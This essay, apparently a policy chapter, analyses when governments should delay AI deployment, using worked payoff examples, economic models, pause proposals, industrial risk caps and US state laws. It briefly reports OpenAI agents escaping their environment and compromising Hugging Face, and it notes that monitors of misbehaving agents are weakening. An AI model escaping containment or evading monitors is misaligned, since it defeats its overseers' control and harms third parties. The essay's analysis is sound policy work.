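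### A choice over two periods

Suppose that deploying an AI system pays 10 in each of two periods but carries a 5% chance of a permanent loss of 300. A test lasting one period would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. The options are worth:

- Never deploy: 0
- Deploy now: 10 + 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5
- Wait for the test, then deploy if the system is safe: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

An official who compares only the first two options will deploy. Waiting gives up the first payment of 10 but nearly doubles the expected value, because the country finds out about a dangerous system in time. The gain comes entirely from this information, because without a test, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, or −5, and an official who waited would never deploy.

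The case for waiting also depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose the harm were 150 in each period, and officials could end it by withdrawing the system after the first period. Deploying now would then be worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 12, more than waiting. When officials can stop the harm, trying the system and correcting mistakes is the better policy.

People who think disaster is unlikely can accept all this and still refuse to wait. If *p* is the chance of disaster, waiting for the perfect test beats deploying now when

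10 × (1 − p) > 20 − 300p

which requires *p* to be above about 3.4%.

### Imperfect tests and rivals who don't wait

Real tests miss things. Let *s* be the share of dangerous systems that the test catches. A dangerous system that slips through pays 10 in the second period and costs 300, so waiting beats deploying now only if

9.5 − 0.05 × (1 − s) × 290 > 5

This holds when *s* is above about 69%. False alarms weaken the case for waiting less than missed dangerous systems do. A test that caught every dangerous system could wrongly reject up to 47% of the safe ones, and waiting would still be the better choice.

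A rival may also deploy a similar system during the wait. Let *r* be the chance that, if the technology is dangerous, the rival causes the same permanent loss anyway. With a perfect test, waiting wins only if

9.5 − 0.05 × r × 300 > 5

so *r* must be below 30%. The two problems make each other worse:

| Dangerous systems the test catches | Waiting wins if the rival's chance is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
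| 90% | 23% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 69% | About zero |

Nobody knows the catch rate for catastrophic AI systems, because there is no collection of known examples to try a test on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK AI Security Institute's December report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

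### When time alone brings knowledge

Governments can also limit how widely a technology is used while they learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to give it up, and the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become by then.

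In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the new technology at that point cannot switch back to the old one. By Bayes' rule, if no disaster has occurred, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

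If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. Faster growth raises the damage a disaster would do. It also makes output in the distant future more valuable relative to output now, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little output if the technology turns out to be safe.

These delays are long partly because the new technology is assumed to start out no better than the old. With the lower growth rate, the formula then implies that no industry should use it for about 18 years. If the new technology instead starts out 35% better, about 5% of industries should adopt it at once, but full adoption still takes more than 30 years. The results therefore support slow adoption either way, though the dates are not a timetable for AI.

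Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too early, because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. A tax tailored to each industry would correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the harm. A simpler rule is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen enough, and allow it in the others. They see the EU's high-risk category as a similar approach, and think such rules should change as society learns more.

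### When learning requires deployment

All of this assumes that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms show up only once people use a system. For example, researchers in a laboratory can measure whether a chatbot gives pupils wrong answers, but they can't see how a school system will change its homework and exams once pupils use it.

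Learning by doing can favour speed. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 40% chance of doing harm of 30 per period. Only a period of full use would show whether it is harmful, and officials could then withdraw it. The first period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2, so an official who ignored learning would refuse to deploy the system. But there is a 60% chance that it proves safe and brings another 10 in the second period, which adds 6 to the expected value and raises the total to 4. Officials should therefore deploy the system even if they expect a net loss in the first period.

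Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, officials who start out optimistic should slow down, since they would otherwise commit fully before learning anything. Those who start out pessimistic may still do well to allow some use, as long as good news could change their minds.

This applies to catastrophes only if the harm grows with the number of users, as it does in Gans's model. In the earlier example of a 5% chance of losing 300, suppose no laboratory test exists, but releasing the system to a tenth of users for one period would reveal any danger. If the damage is proportional to use, the trial risks a loss of only 30 and is worth 1 + 9.5 − 0.05 × 30 = 9, almost as much as the perfect test. If a single copy can cause the whole loss, the trial is worth 1 + 9.5 − 15 = −4.5.

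Misinformation and job losses, two of the harms Gans has in mind, mostly belong to the first kind, while a model that escapes its developer's control or helps one user make a pathogen belongs to the second. The argument for learning by doing is therefore sound for most AI products but weak for the dangers that make people want to wait.

In both cases, Gans also suggests that governments pay for research on alternative AI designs. This would preserve option value without delaying anyone, because regulators would have something to switch to if the dominant design proved harmful. Nuclear power is an example of a worse design becoming dominant, since military needs helped determine which reactors became standard, and this made them somewhat less safe and efficient.

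### What is lost while waiting

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the two-period example, waiting gives up a payment of 10. If part of that payment represents medicine, some patients will die before it arrives. Poorer countries count delay as a harm for the same reason. Waiting is better than deploying now only if the permanent harm it causes, beyond the lost payment, is less than 4.5.

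The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks these costs are enormous. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

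(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* below 97%. The figure depends on the medical promise. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. His basic formula, which treats distant years of life as equal to near ones, gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
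|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages for progress are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest delays come when research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and little waiting is needed if it is very fast.

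However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years to live by assuming that 2.5% of them die each year, which would be more than 200 million deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of people. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using the lower rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years long.

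Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it out for length. Including future generations would generally favour longer delays, since a ten-year wait would affect them little, while extinction would mean they never exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring haste and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, Häggström, who is 58, has more to gain from early medical breakthroughs than most people.

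Bostrom is closer to the critics on when to pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself instead of guessing at its design. He advises moving quickly until then, and afterwards being ready to pause for some months, or a few years, before full deployment. He also adds tests to the model. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails any one test 20% of the time, so passing one test is only weak evidence that it is safe. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, instead of setting a fixed launch date.

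### Proposals to buy time

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. The signatories want governments to create an option that they could later decide not to use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down now.

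Some waiting already happens without such tools, but in two recent cases the terms of the delay were set after a problem was found. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had capabilities like those that led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

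In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would also cover models that a company uses only internally. He also proposed outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

A short wait is much easier to justify than a long one. If each period in the example lasts a year, a 90-day wait gives up about 2.5 in benefits instead of 10. Deploying now is still worth 5, but waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.95 × 17.5, or about 16.6. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

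| Waiting beats deploying now only if | One-year wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of disaster is above | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| The test catches more than | 69% | 18% |
| The chance that a rival causes the harm anyway is below | 30% | 78% |
| Any further cost of waiting is below | 4.5 | 11.6 |

A 90-day test would probably catch fewer dangerous systems than a one-year test, but it could miss four out of five and still be worth the time. The payoffs are invented, so these limits are not estimates for real models. The comparison between the columns shows more generally that even a poor test can justify a short wait.

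Supporters of a halt think 90 days is far too short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, potentially for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. They would also restrict research into better algorithms. People could still use current AI systems.

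Scher and colleagues dispute two of the example's assumptions. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and at 10% deploying now is worth 20 − 30, or −10, so never deploying would be better. They also argue that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so no adequate test will be ready after one period. At the original 5%, deploying now is worth 5 and a permanent halt is worth 0, so deploying now is better. A long temporary halt could still be worthwhile if the benefits last for centuries after it ends.

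The proposal has acknowledged drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Bostrom adds that a temporary ban might become permanent, or drive the work into secret military programmes. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet, although, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter for a moratorium on superintelligence.

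### The objections about China and regulatory capture

The usual objection to waiting is that China would not wait. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The lead has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best public closed ones. A 90-day American pause could use up that lead. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies are still in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described, even as more people in the industry come to think a slowdown may be needed.

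In the example, this objection means that the rival is likely to cause the harm. Suppose the chance is 100%. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 15, or −5.5, and deploying now is worth 5. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, and the whole difference comes from benefits collected before it happens. A government that believes this has a good reason not to wait alone, but going first doesn't make its people any safer. It also has a strong reason to lower the rival's chance of causing the harm, which is what the letter's signatories ask for. The talks between Washington and Beijing could help, though neither government has agreed to wait.

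In another version of the objection, China's system works well and China gains military or economic power by having it first. This belongs in the last row of the table, as a further loss from waiting. That loss alone would make a 90-day wait a mistake only if it were larger than a full year of the system's benefits. This is possible if a lead of a few months permanently decides the balance of power, but implausible if the United States can catch up.

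Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still prevent a disaster, so the charge doesn't settle whether to wait. But a captured regulator might choose a test that the leading companies pass easily, which would lower the catch rate, and weaker competition would add to the losses from waiting.

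The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A compulsory wait would hold back whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give its competitors time to catch up. Risk assessments and evaluators inside laboratories burden small developers more than large ones. Lawmakers could remove much of that burden by exempting developers below a computing threshold, as the EU and South Korea already do.

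## Setting a limit on catastrophic risk instead of balancing it

Waiting only postpones the question of how much risk to accept. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear power stations answer it in advance by setting a risk limit that normally cannot be exceeded, whatever the benefits. Several researchers want a similar limit for AI, but none of the governments covered here has adopted one.

### How industrial regulators cap accidents

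The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. In the middle region, a company may take the risk but must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks in the bottom region are so small that inspectors would not usually ask for further precautions.

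Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), members of the public should not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity imposed on them in the wider interest of society. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE also limits the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is "more than one in five thousand per annum".

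HSE based that limit on a political judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the installations, and after safety improvements ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter. The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets the unacceptable level of risk for a whole site at a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 or more people. Inspectors do not press for improvements when the chance is below 1 in 10 million per year. If a site exceeds the unacceptable level and has no clear plan to reduce the risk quickly, inspectors should consider shutting it down.

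Below the cap, a company must still adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reports a former HSE head's suggestion that the cost could reach about twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and around ten times for higher ones, before it counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of ten, a company would have to buy a safeguard with an expected benefit of $10 billion at any price up to $100 billion. ONR also rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

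### Extending the limit to eight billion deaths

HSE's limit for 50 deaths allows 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01, expected deaths a year. Keeping that number constant extends the limit to larger disasters, so the maximum frequency for *N* deaths is 0.01 ÷ *N*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, drew the line the same way. The table also extends the nuclear limit.

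| Deaths | Maximum per year, from HSE's limit | Maximum per year, from ONR's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 800 million | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 800 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

No published forecast for AI comes close to meeting the HSE limit. Even if AI progress is slow, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) at about 0.018% a year. That is some 14 million times the HSE limit for that many deaths.

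The line may be too strict for AI. HSE warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam. AI could also serve far more people than a chemical site does, so an allowance of 0.01 expected deaths a year may be unreasonably small for it. On the other hand, the line gives no extra weight to huge disasters, since it allows the same number of expected deaths at every size. HSE also says that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", which would mean a limit of zero.

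Another response is that no available evidence could show that a system met the limit. If systems of one type run for a combined *n* years without a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident that the annual risk is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a risk below 1 in 5,000 therefore takes 15,000 years without a disaster, which a large industry can accumulate across its sites, but showing a risk below 1 in 800 billion takes 2.4 trillion years. A theoretical safety argument would not be enough either. If the risk is 1% when the argument is faulty, the chance of a fault would have to be below 1 in 8 billion, and Ord and colleagues found far higher error rates in science.

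Both responses are right about the extended line, but HSE's limit for individuals gives a more useful comparison. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying equals the probability of extinction, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies without any extension. If a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk is a tenth of its probability, so the limit caps the disaster's probability at 1 in 1,000 a year. The slow-progress forecast of about 1 in 5,600 is below this cap, though well above the broadly acceptable level of 1 in 100,000. The median expert's forecast under rapid progress, about 1 in 450 a year until 2030, is more than twice the cap. The cap is lenient. HSE says its individual limits "rarely bite" because society usually objects to large accidents at much lower levels of risk.

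### Limits on probability and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early detailed case for AI risk limits. A limit might state that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum. They did not specify the numbers. They also distinguished risk limits from capability limits, which state what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. Capability is only a proxy for risk, but testers can measure it much more reliably. They therefore advised companies to choose a risk limit, use it to help set capability limits, and base decisions mainly on the capability limits.

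Suppose the risk limit for a biological attack with a model's help is 1 in 100,000 a year. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year will try, that 1 in 100 will get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those will succeed with the model's help:

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. The developer could make the safeguards ten times as hard to get past, or set a capability limit low enough that only 1 in 10,000 groups would succeed. But if 100 groups try instead of ten, the risk from a model that passes the same capability test is again ten times the limit. A capability limit therefore keeps the risk within the limit only if the assumptions about other factors, such as the number of groups and the strength of the safeguards, are correct.

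Regulators must also divide a limit between models. If they allow a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and 50 frontier models are in use, each model's share is 1 in 500,000. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the limit covers only the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Researchers have since focused on improving risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building a numerical model of a risk and applies them to AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update one link, such as how often a safeguard fails, and see how the overall risk estimate changes. But Jackson, Raman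 and Kryś (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, still find no rigorous quantitative methods for the systemic risk assessments that many proposed rules require. Most developers' criteria for acceptable risk remain capability limits, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

For the most extreme outcomes, a limit on capability may be better than a limit on probability. In its draft, ONR asks nuclear operators to show that the worst radioactive releases are "practically eliminated", meaning either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Similarly, a model that cannot copy itself to another computer cannot escape that way, whatever its goals. A capability limit avoids the need to calculate a tiny probability, but it depends on tests that reveal everything the model can do.

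### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk with numbers that resemble a risk limit. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

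HSE and California both set their threshold at 50 people, but only HSE set a maximum frequency. California's threshold determines which dangers a company must write about. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, describe how it sets capability thresholds, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also give the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

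SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to risk thresholds and safeguards, but it sets no minimum standard for either. A developer could accept a 1% annual chance of 50 deaths, disclose its assessment honestly and release the model without violating SB 53. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* overstates the law by describing it as requiring measurable risk thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

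New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced most of its substance. The amended law uses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its aim as "to create more transparency" and, like SB 53, sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

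The earlier bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would exclude most low-probability catastrophes. The amendment can cover them, because a risk can be foreseeable and material even at a probability of 1%.

Disclosure can still reduce risk. Investors, customers and journalists may punish a company that admits to a serious danger, and incident reports would give analysts some of the data their models lack. But a company that expects enough profit from a release can go ahead despite the bad publicity.

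### A court test for blocking models

In 2026 Anthropic circulated a confidential federal AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would change. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

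Unlike current practice, a court test would give the United States a published condition for halting a model, and a judge could stop officials from blocking one for political reasons. But the government would have to show that a disaster was "imminent", which it might never be able to do when the risk is steady. Suppose a model has a constant 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a million deaths. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but the chance of disaster in any given month is only about 1 in 12,000. A nuclear site with the same annual chance of killing just 100 people would be 100 times over ONR's limit.

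| Rule | Harm covered | Maximum probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion | 50 or more deaths from one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | Reduce the risk or, normally, stop |
| ONR's draft | 100 or more deaths from one nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | Possible shutdown |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None | Disclosure and reporting |
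| Anthropic's bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | None reported | A court may allow the government to block the model |

The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, while a risk limit normally puts it on the company. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not require either of them to prove danger.

### Objections to limits

A risk limit needs a probability estimate just as much as a cost-benefit test does. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main argument against risk limits, and for now they would use limits to inform decisions but not to settle them. British nuclear inspectors similarly treat their numerical criteria as a guide with no legal status of its own.

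A limit does need less precise risk estimates than balancing does, though. If the cap is 1 in 1,000 a year, an expert who puts a model's risk at 1% and another who puts it at 20% can agree that it exceeds the cap. Regulators can also decide in advance what to do when nobody has a good estimate. If HSE has good reason to fear serious harm but cannot estimate its likelihood, it regulates as though a credible bad scenario were true. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. Missing evidence then counts against the product, whereas under India's principle of innovation over restraint it tends to count in favour of release.

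The objection that a cap sacrifices benefits is harder to answer. In Jones's calculations, a person with a risk aversion of 3 should accept a one-time extinction risk of about 25% if AI would also halve mortality. HSE's individual limit would allow a total risk of only about 1% over a century. A cap copied from industry could therefore block a gamble that would leave people better off on average.

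Officials can consider benefits when they set the cap. Maritime regulators, for instance, worked out how much economic benefit aviation produces per expected death and applied the ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues note that company revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. A developer whose model exceeds the cap can return with a safer one, so society loses the benefits only during the delay, unless nobody ever finds a way to make the model safe enough.

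Finally, companies may end up setting their own limits. California and New York leave developers to set capability thresholds, much as the EU's Code leaves them to decide which risks are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that scores risks from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. In the developer's example, safeguards lower a score from 49 to 5, with no explanation of why 5 is acceptable. If each factor is a whole number from 1 to 4, as the maximum of 64 suggests, neither 49 nor 5 is a possible score.

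In the nuclear industry, operators calculate their own risks and may use their own criteria, but ONR compares the results with levels it has set itself. AI companies would still have a reason to produce low estimates under such a system, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different outside assessors to judge each step of a possible attack, without asking any of them for the total risk. A public authority should choose the limit. British ministers could follow the example of Canvey Island by publishing an estimate of the risk from frontier AI, letting Parliament debate it and then deciding whether the risk is tolerable. They could start with the loss-of-control scenarios in DSIT's unpublished register.
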